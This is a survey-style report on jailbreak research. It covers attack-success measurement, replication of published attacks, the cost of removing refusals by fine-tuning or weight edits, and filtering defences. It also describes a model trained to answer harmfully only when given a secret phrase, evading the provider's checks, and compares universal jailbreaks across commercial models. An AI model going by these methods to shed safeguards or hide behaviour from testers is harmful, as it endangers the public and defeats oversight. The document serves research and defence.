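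A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models, even when it is equally accurate on both. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on both model A and model B, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of answers from each correctly. On model A it recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly accepts 16 per cent of failures, so the measured ASR is 46 per cent. On model B it recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly accepts 30 per cent of failures, so the measured ASR is 60 per cent. One attack paper reports a similar problem in practice. Its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

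The argument applies to comparisons. One harmful answer, checked by an expert, is enough to show that a model can be jailbroken, whatever the ASR. An attacker who needs only that answer doesn't have to know whether the attack is 10 points better than another. But claims that a new model is safer than the last one, or that jailbreaking has become harder, depend on comparisons, so they must meet both conditions.

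### Rebuilding thirty attacks

The largest replication study here, by Fang and colleagues, was more reassuring about published numbers than the evidence above. They used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers that described them. One agent planned the work, another wrote the code and a third checked it against the plan. For 22 attacks the agents could also consult the original code, while for the other eight they had only the paper. Rebuilding a typical attack took about half an hour.

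For each attack, Fang and colleagues chose one result from the paper's main table, usually the one for the most recent GPT model. They tried to match the requests, target model, settings and judge. They used GPT-4o as the judge where the original was unavailable or impractical, including three cases where people had done the judging. The gap is the reproduced ASR minus the reported ASR.

The average gap was only +0.26 percentage points, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that average. Fang and colleagues put the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, at 5.7 points. (Three gaps in their results table do not match the rates beside them, and correcting those raises the average to 5.9.) Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed by more than 10.

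The largest increase over a published success rate was 20 points, from 68 to 88 per cent. Fang and colleagues attribute this to more reliable code, with better retries and fewer invalid prompts, which means the rebuilt attack was somewhat stronger than the one in the paper. The largest drop was 16 points, from 72 to 56 per cent. The logic of that rebuilt attack matched the original code, so the difference probably came from details such as message formatting and limits on answer length.

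Fang and colleagues also treated low and high results differently. If an attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, an agent tried once more to find and fix the cause. Six attacks went through this extra step, and their average shortfall dropped from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Attacks that exceeded their published rates got no such correction. Without the extra step, the average for all 30 attacks would probably have been between one and two points below the published rates. That is still close, but the extra step partly explains why the reported average matched them almost perfectly.

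Some attacks succeeded far more often when they were rebuilt with the original code. Fang and colleagues took five selected attacks and compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the code. The average attack success rate was 66.5 per cent without the code and 86.3 per cent with it, while the papers reported an average of 77.0 per cent. Simple attacks gained about 5 points from the code, and the most elaborate one gained nearly 49. A team that fails to reproduce a complicated attack from its description may therefore have missed a detail that the paper left out.

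These results are compatible with the Scots Gaelic case because Fang and colleagues kept the original definition of success wherever they could, so a judge that had accepted useless answers the first time could accept them again. Their study shows that another team following the same procedure gets roughly the same success rate for most of these attacks, but not that this rate measures how often the attacks produce useful answers.

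They then tested all 30 attacks the same way, using AdvBench requests, ten target models and GPT-4o as the judge. An attack could score very differently from one model to the next.

| Target model | Average ASR over 30 attacks | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | No attack scored below 50% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | High rates across most kinds of attack |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | High rates across most kinds of attack |
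| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | Six attacks scored 0%, one scored 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | Fifteen attacks scored 0%, one scored 82% |

One attack scored 100 per cent on Qwen3-14B, 94 per cent on GPT-5.1 and 0 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the published rates that Fang and colleagues reproduced were for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so even an accurate rate from one of those papers is a poor predictor of success on a newer model. Averages across attacks can also mislead, because an attacker who knows which attack works on GPT-OSS-120B can expect to succeed 82 per cent of the time, even if the other 29 attacks fail. By December 2026 all of these models were at least a year old, and the test used only one judge, so the general pattern is more informative than the individual numbers.

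### Why many results are hard to repeat

Fang and colleagues could use most of the original target models because companies had not yet withdrawn them. The judge may also be a hosted model, and Souly and colleagues warn that results may stop being reproducible if the provider changes it. Partly for this reason, they also released a small judge that researchers can run themselves.

Hosted models can vary even without an announced update. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, ran a small test on Grok, xAI's hosted model, and found that the success rate varied considerably with the model settings and factors such as the time of day. A single run at a different hour could therefore look like a failed replication. Fang and colleagues held the random elements constant where the software allowed it, but still describe their gaps as estimates because some hosted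 models can give different answers to identical requests.

Safety concerns also make results harder to check. Publishing every prompt and answer would let others verify a result, but it would also give a working attack to anyone who wanted one. Souly and colleagues avoid some of this problem by asking only for information that is already easy to find, but such requests reveal less about the most dangerous subjects, where a jailbreak would matter most. A team may have good reasons to withhold its prompts, but readers then have to trust its numbers.

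Gaps in reporting are easier to avoid. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from the published code. Most published records also lack the detail needed to correct an unfair comparison afterwards. For their own case study, the researchers ran new experiments because the old ones had not logged enough data to reanalyse.

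### The price of checking a claim

Shukla and colleagues tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models with more than 11,000 requests. They estimate that repeating the whole study would take about 107,000 hours, or roughly 12 years, on a single high-end graphics processor. This rough estimate assumes that each combination of jailbreak and model takes 80 hours to run and 30 hours to judge. At a hypothetical $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $320,000, even if many processors shared the work to finish sooner.

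Judging was a large part of the work. Shukla and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4.1 as the judge, with worked examples and written reasons, would have cost up to $41,000. A smaller commercial model would have cost about $1,600, but about 6 per cent of its verdicts were not in the required format. They chose an open-weight judge that was about 94 per cent accurate on their validation set. Some of the reference verdicts in that set came from another AI model, so the accuracy figure is approximate.

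Most checks are much smaller. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. With that many requests, the average score is accurate to within about 0.05 at 90 per cent confidence. The cost of a check therefore depends mainly on what the second team wants to establish.

A comparison of two attacks needs about 290 requests for each to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80 and 70 per cent. If each request gets up to 100 tries, the two attacks together could require 58,000 answers. At the five cents per try used earlier, that comes to $2,900 before any judging. Having people rate every answer at about $1.80 each, the rate Souly and colleagues paid, would add more than $100,000.

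An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try would pay about $5 on average for one useful answer. The attacker can stop there, but a researcher measuring the success rate has to pay for all the failures too, because they count towards the percentage. A researcher can show that a jailbreak works at all for roughly what an attacker would spend, but measuring how well it works, or showing that it works better than another, can cost hundreds or thousands of times more.

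AI agents are reducing the labour of reproducing attacks. If an agent can rebuild an attack in half an hour, a team no longer needs weeks of programming before it can test a published claim. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could also help people misuse the attacks.

### What a reproducible report has to state

Nguyen and colleagues end their study with a list of what another team would need, which overlaps with the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues. The most important items are these.

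| What to report | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| What counts as success, and whether the percentage counts requests or answers | A non-refusal and a useful answer can give very different rates |
| The requests, how the authors chose them and which policy they break | Some "harmful" requests are harmless, repetitive or impossible to answer |
| The exact model version, system instructions and settings | Small differences in formatting or answer length can change the result |
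| The attack code, number of tries, stopping rule and use of other models | A larger budget can reverse a ranking |
| The result for unaltered requests with the same number of tries | Persistence alone may explain much of the success |
| The judge's version, instructions and threshold, with error rates for each model and attack | A judge may be more generous to some models or attacks |
| Results from several complete runs | One run cannot show how much the rate varies by chance |

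Saving every prompt and answer, including the failures, is particularly valuable for hosted models, because a second team can still apply a different judge to the saved answers if the company later changes or withdraws the model. Excerpts can mislead readers, as with the Scots Gaelic result, which looked convincing until they saw more than the first few lines of the answer. If the answers are too dangerous to publish, the authors can keep them for reviewers they trust.

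## Experiments that retrain or edit the model

Someone who can change a model can make it stop refusing, either by training it a little more or by editing its weights directly, instead of searching for a prompt that gets past its refusals. For a large open-weight model, the computing power for this cost up to $200 in 2023 and a few dollars by 2024. Researchers have since tried to raise this cost, with mixed results.

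### Why a little training undoes refusal

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves in place most of what it learned in pretraining, such as facts about poisons. An attacker's training therefore often only has to remove the refusal, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). Measurements in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. Removing refusal from Llama 3 models greatly increased how often they complied but barely changed their scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

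Refusal usually shows in the first few words of an answer. A model picks each word based on the words before it, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens by agreeing tends to continue with help. When Kuo and colleagues supplied an agreeable opening themselves, the ASR on one set of requests rose from 15 to 30 per cent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 13 to 20 per cent for one with 8 billion. The opening words therefore can't fully explain refusal, at least in the larger model.

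Refusal also depends heavily on a few directions inside the model. At each layer, the model represents a request as thousands of numbers, which define a point in a high-dimensional space. Harmful requests tend to lie to one side of harmless ones, and the line from one group to the other gives a direction. Experiments in 2024 showed that a single such direction controls much of refusal. Editing the weights to remove it stops most refusals without any training.

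On the 8-billion-parameter model, such an edit raised the ASR from 5–13 per cent to 85–97 per cent, depending on the set of requests. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any version worked, so a single edited model would have a lower ASR.

Retraining is cheap partly because the attacker doesn't have to adjust every parameter. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion parameters takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, according to Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*. That is about ten high-end processors' worth. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model consists of large tables of numbers, and for a table W with d rows and k columns the correction is the product of two narrow tables:

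new W = W + B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training sets only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. If d and k are both 10,000 and r is 10, it sets 200,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Storing the original weights less precisely reduces memory use further, and together the two methods make it possible to train a model with 70 billion parameters on one processor.

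The finished correction is a file of less than 100 megabytes. Once one person has paid to find it, anyone else can add it to their own copy of the same model at almost no cost.

### The price from 2023 to 2024

The cheapest early experiment retrained a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train it on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. They tested it on 330 other requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Training raised the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

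They did the same to Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open-weight model. Ten examples raised the share from 0.3 to 50 per cent in five training steps, or updates of the weights. With 100 examples it reached 80 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), written by one of the researchers, describes the cost and effort as similar for the closed and open models.

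The 20 cents covers only the training, not the work of choosing and checking the examples or the charges for using the model afterwards. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were, but not whether their instructions would work.

Qi and colleagues found that customers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless examples. Training on a popular set of ordinary instructions raised the share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2-Chat 7B.

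Later that month, researchers connected with the nonprofit Palisade Research reported on larger open-weight models. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety fine-tuning of Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 and kept its general capabilities. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained a model five times as large, also for less than $200, using one rented processor.

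The researchers wrote a new test of 783 requests because AdvBench left out many of the most serious risks. The original 70B model refused 78.9 per cent of them and the retrained one 0.4 per cent, or three requests. These figures come from searching the answers for refusal phrases, a method that often counts useless answers as successes. A person also read all 783 answers from the retrained model and found four refusals, but this doesn't show that the other answers were useful.

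The retrained model kept its general ability. Its score went from 62 to 63 per cent on a broad knowledge test and from 82 to 83 per cent on a test of common-sense sentence completion. Retraining also worked better than a simple prompt. On AdvBench, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 30 to 50 per cent of requests when given a basic jailbreak prompt, while the retrained models refused none with the same prompt.

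By July 2024, the computing cost of removing a model's safety fine-tuning had fallen to almost nothing. Using standard methods on a single processor, Volkov removed it from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods, also on a single processor, cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes. The safety fine-tuning could also be removed from the 8B model in half an hour on a free cloud service. Volkov credits better algorithms for the drop from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

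The altered models scored about as well as the originals on exam-style questions, and their success rates on harmful requests were similar to those of the best prompt attacks. Volkov warns that a model with a high success rate may still produce gibberish, and leaves a proper comparison of answer quality for later work. The quoted times exclude the time spent building the training examples, which the team had already done for earlier studies.

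These prices aren't strictly comparable, because the models and methods differ. The closest comparison is between the two 70B models, where the upper limit on the price fell from $200 to $2.50 in under a year. At that price, the attacker's skill and the training examples matter more than the computing bill. Someone who downloads an already altered model needs neither the skill nor the examples. According to Volkov, a good altered version of Llama 3 70B was public within 20 days.

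### Newer open-weight models

Removing refusal still works on newer open-weight models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and attack, they searched 40 configurations and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score (from 0 for useless to 1 for fully helpful) among those that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general test.

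Every model reached more than 0.74 under at least one attack. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

The limit on lost ability makes these figures more credible. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent on the general test, and would probably be of little use. But the reported scores are the best of 40 configurations, and an attacker who tried only one would usually do worse. Trying all 40 would cost $30 if each took a quarter of an hour on one processor at $3 an hour.

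A damaged model can still get a high harmfulness score, even when the judge considers the quality of its answers. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), another FAR.AI study, retrained a 70B version of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers. One attempt scored 93 per cent for harmfulness, but the model had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. The researchers instead reported a version that scored over 80 per cent and usually gave detailed answers, some with reasoning.

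All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers rarely publish such tests of their own releases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that OpenAI was the only developer of a leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, to report trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release.

### Larger models have more to expose

Refusal matters more when the model behind it knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure this in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They defined

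effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards.

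Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with as many as 95 per cent. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest. If both complied with 95 per cent of requests, their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With refusal intact, most models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only models with refusal intact would see almost no change from one generation to the next, even as their underlying dangerous capability grew.

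The measure is crude. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still score 0.25 by guessing at random among four options. The measure is also too high if a model does better on harmless questions than on the dangerous tasks they stand for, and it ignores the quality of written answers. Retraining typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the weights hardly lowered it. The result for the 405B model comes from a compressed copy because the full one was too large for the team's eight processors.

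### Fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's examples, add its own safety examples, and test the trained model. Qi and colleagues tried all three measures on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

Screening tools differed in how many harmful training examples they caught. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers to them, and the screening built into the fine-tuning service did not stop the attack. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100 examples. The researchers also wrote ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them, and none of the screening tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged them. Training on these ten examples raised the share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating from 0 to 87.3 per cent.

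Adding safety examples helped more. With 100 of them alongside the 100 harmful ones, the share fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still well above the original model's 1.8 per cent. Tests of the finished model are easier to evade. The researchers trained a version that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3 per cent of requests containing a secret phrase but only 4.2 per cent of those without it, so a company that didn't know the phrase would have seen little wrong.

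The team told OpenAI about its results before publishing them. In February 2025, *Illusory Safety* reported that the problem remained in the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. None had scored above 6 per cent for harmfulness before training, and all scored above 80 per cent afterwards. OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude screened the training data, so the *Illusory Safety* researchers hid their harmful examples among harmless ones. Google's service did not block harmful data. The researchers thought that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks, and criticised the companies for not having one.

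*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the tests to newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers trained each model to respond to a particular jailbreak prompt and then used that prompt in their requests. This combined method scored 0.8 or more on StrongREJECT and was far more effective than either technique alone. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after plain training on harmful examples, and several strong prompt attacks without training scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

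A job cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. GPT-4.1 took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's time. The average cost was about 250 times that of the 20-cent attack of 2023. Some of the increase comes from using larger models, and hiding harmful examples among harmless ones means paying to train on both. Screening therefore seems to raise the price, but $50 won't deter many people. The $50 doesn't include the price of a new account if the company closes the old one.

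A company can also limit the damage by choosing which models to offer. Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest Anthropic model in these tests, was the smallest member of a family from early 2024, so removing its refusals exposed much less capability than removing them from Anthropic's best model would have. Companies can add filters, tighten screening or withdraw a model at any time, so results from mid-2025 are weak evidence about what a customer could do in December 2026.

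### Training a model to resist tampering

Nobody can screen what people do with downloaded weights, so the resistance has to be in the weights. In one method, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model for harm during training, checks the result and adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse after such retraining. Another method, SEAM, ties harmful and harmless abilities together so that any training towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything. The attacker should end up with a model that complies but is too damaged to be useful.

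Such defences have mostly failed when other teams tested them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers broke the best ones within several hundred. A defence may hold against the attacks its designers simulated but fail when someone changes the settings slightly. Dombrowski and colleagues note that such small changes have defeated supposedly tamper-resistant models.

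Hossain and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 8B model and found that it lowered the model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

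Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and very few harmful examples. One defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could be useful in a fine-tuning service, where the company controls the length of training, or against accidental damage. They are little help with downloaded weights, because the attacker can train for longer.

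An attacker may be able to break a defended model by editing its weights, without retraining it. Kuo and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 8B models protected with SEAM and TAR. For SEAM, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent or less to between 73 and 96 per cent on three sets of requests. It rose less for TAR, from 5 to 26 per cent on one set and from 4 to 62 per cent on another. On the third set, the paper gives two results for what appears to be the same attack on TAR, 33 and 77 per cent, so the comparison with SEAM on that set is unreliable.

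In these figures, a request again counts as a success if any of 96 edits worked, but the result for SEAM doesn't depend on trying that many. A single edit, chosen on separate requests, succeeded on 58 per cent of one set and 84 per cent of another, but only 8 per cent of the third. With ten edits, the success rate was at least 70 per cent on all three. Kuo and colleagues propose training models against this kind of edit as well, which lowered success rates by 10 to 20 per cent.

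Unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining, rather than teach the model to withhold it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these techniques have tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers have broken leading methods by training the model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

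If a model never learned a subject, a few examples of compliance can't supply the knowledge, so the attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A more selective version passed suspicious documents to a second model for review, and used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

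They then retrained the filtered models on specialist biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models still resisted relearning the missing knowledge, and filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier defences in the comparison. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid the other defences but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

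In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the pretraining data and also used some of them, at regular intervals during pretraining, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much retraining on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

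| Safeguard | Model size | Effect of retraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 7 billion | Half of answers had the highest harmfulness rating after 5 steps | Qi and colleagues |
| Tamper-resistant training | Various | Outside testers broke the best methods within several hundred steps | Hossain and colleagues |
| Filtered pretraining data | 6.9 billion | Still resistant after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |
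| Filtered pretraining data | 1 billion | Matched the unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion | Matched the unfiltered model after 2.09 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |

Suppression made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did. This advantage grew with model size and was only about threefold at 113 million parameters. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data.

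The two filtering experiments measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though one model withstood retraining on 305 million tokens and the other failed after 100,000. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. A model can improve at that partly by learning how such papers are written. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed, so the table doesn't give a general figure for how much retraining a filter can withstand.

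Retraining is cheap even for the most durable filtered models. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two processors, which comes to about $100 at $3 an hour each. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly points out that an attack of thousands of training steps, which some defences survive, may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering adds more to the attacker's work than to the price. The attacker has to find a large body of accurate specialist text, and probably has to know enough about the subject to choose it and to check what the model has learned.

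A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such text prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages used together. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

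How well filtering works is less clear for models trained on biological sequences than for language models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning may restore the missing abilities. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could predict the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal representations about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the results for language models carry over.

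Filtering also works only against harms that depend on specialist knowledge. A model can learn to write a convincing scam email from ordinary letters and advertisements.

### When the untuned model is already public

Some people object that these experiments remove a safeguard that could already be bypassed. Developers often release the base model, which has had no safety fine-tuning, alongside the chat version, as Meta did with Llama 2. Anyone who wanted a model without refusals could train the base model to follow instructions and leave refusals out of the examples. On this view, Meta's safety fine-tuning was meant to give ordinary users a well-behaved chatbot, and it is unfair to call it a failure just because a determined person can undo it.

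Good evidence supports the practical part of this objection. Lermen and colleagues report that while they were working on Llama 2-Chat, other people had already trained the base model to help with everything, including malicious tasks, and had published the resulting models. Those models refused slightly more often than the team's own but still answered the large majority of harmful requests.

The comparison by Hossain and colleagues also suggests that an attacker loses little by starting from a base model. After tampering, the base version of Qwen3-4B was more harmful on average than the tuned version (0.84 against 0.76). The tuned Llama 3 models scored higher than their base versions, apparently because they gave better answers, but the difference was very small at 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

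The objection holds when the base model is public, has the same knowledge as the chat version and is easy to train into a usable assistant. In that case, removing refusal from the chat version saves the attacker some work but adds little to what they could already do. The release is still no safer, because the base model has no refusals to remove.

The objection that an attacker could use the base model instead fails when the developer releases only the tuned model, or when later training has added abilities that the base model lacks. For example, an attacker who wants long reasoning has a reason to start from the tuned model and remove its refusals carefully. The objection also doesn't apply to fine-tuning services for closed models, whose base versions the public can't download. If the developer filtered the pretraining data, the base model lacks the dangerous knowledge too, so the attacker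 gains nothing by switching to it.

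## Automated prompt attacks and the price of finding one

Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window or an API can't alter its weights, so they have to find a prompt that gets past its safeguards. In 2023 and 2024, researchers automated this search in several ways. Gradient searches use the internals of a model the attacker holds to calculate changes to a prompt, and mostly use processor time. Other attacks have a second language model write the prompts, so the attacker pays for that model's output as well as the target's. Resampling, which Hughes and colleagues used, needs little except many queries.

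The most detailed recent prices come from FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026. Its method is simpler than those used in most of these searches. The testers combined known techniques, sent the combinations to four leading commercial models, and counted how many worked reliably.

### Fifteen hundred combinations

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online jailbreaking communities, and usually reworded them. Each candidate attack combined several techniques. A program drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced tester composed another 500. The tester had to spread these 500 evenly over 23 core techniques and did not tailor them to any model, so even the expert set does not represent a full effort to break one system.

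The targets were Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from xAI. The testers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

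The testers worked in three stages, separately for each domain, because sending every candidate with every request would have taken 540,000 queries per model.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least half |
| 2 | 24 others | At least half |
| 3 | All 72 | At least 75%, which counts as a universal jailbreak |

The small first stage keeps most good attacks and lets testers spend little on bad ones. If tries are independent, a candidate that works on 75 per cent of requests passes about 97 per cent of the time, while one that works on 10 per cent passes about 0.5 per cent of the time.

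### Two weak models and two strong ones

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Above about $14,000, if any exist | Above about $14,000, if any exist |

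These counts include any attack that reached the threshold in at least one domain. Six per cent of the random candidates and 77 per cent of the expert ones did so on Grok 4.5, compared with 2 and 46 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with the tester's experience would therefore expect to break Grok 4.5 with their first or second combination, while a random search needs about 16. The $58 price is for someone who doesn't know which techniques work.

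The expert's candidates seemed to exploit the same weaknesses as the random ones. Their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of weak model and domain. The expert's advantage came from leaving out techniques that do nothing or make an attack worse. Expert attacks also worked in three or more domains more often than random ones, most of which worked in only one.

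Expert candidates did much better than random ones on the weak models, so their complete failure on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than the random candidates' failure. The testers also ran those two models at a medium reasoning level in the first stage, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, and still found no universal jailbreaks. They found none in the previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

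Grok improved between versions in only one of five domains, biology, where expert candidates produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.

No attack reached the threshold in biology on any of the four flagship models. This contradicts FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The technical results support the narrower claim that an attack that worked reliably in at least one domain cost $58 on average.

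### Filters in front of the model

Filters probably explain much of the biology result. As a baseline, the testers sent all 360 requests ten times each without any jailbreak, and recorded how often each company's interface rejected a request before the model wrote anything. Grok's interface rejected more than 80 per cent of biology requests, and Gemini's rejected almost all of them. The interfaces rejected far fewer requests in the domains where these models were jailbroken. Gemini's rejected at most 3 per cent in every other domain, while Grok's rejected 39 per cent in chemistry and almost none in cyber or explosives.

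Claude's interface rejected every request in every domain, so the leaderboard is weak evidence of how well Claude Fable 5 itself would refuse if its filter failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface rejected most biology and cyber requests but few on chemistry or explosives. The attacks failed in those two domains as well, so its protection there must come from the model's training or from later checks. The pattern is only suggestive, because the baseline used plain requests, and a filter that catches those may miss disguised versions.

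The models also refused nearly every request without a jailbreak. A request counted as answered if any of the ten tries succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. A test that used only direct requests would have rated all four models as safe or nearly safe.

FAR.AI turned these findings into what it calls a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model needs up-to-date defences that prevent any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several overlapping defences:

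- monitoring the model's private reasoning as well as its answer
- monitoring its internal signals for signs of a harmful answer in progress
- screening requests and responses with separate filters that take account of the whole conversation
- training the model to give the company's instructions priority over the user's
- testing combinations of techniques, since a model may resist each one alone.

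This would require only what some companies already do. Anthropic introduced its layered filters in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, so the two strong models had benefited from more than a year of such work. When the journalist Will Knight asked Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, about the findings, she said that the measures used by Anthropic and OpenAI should be the default, and that the question was why other companies did not use them.

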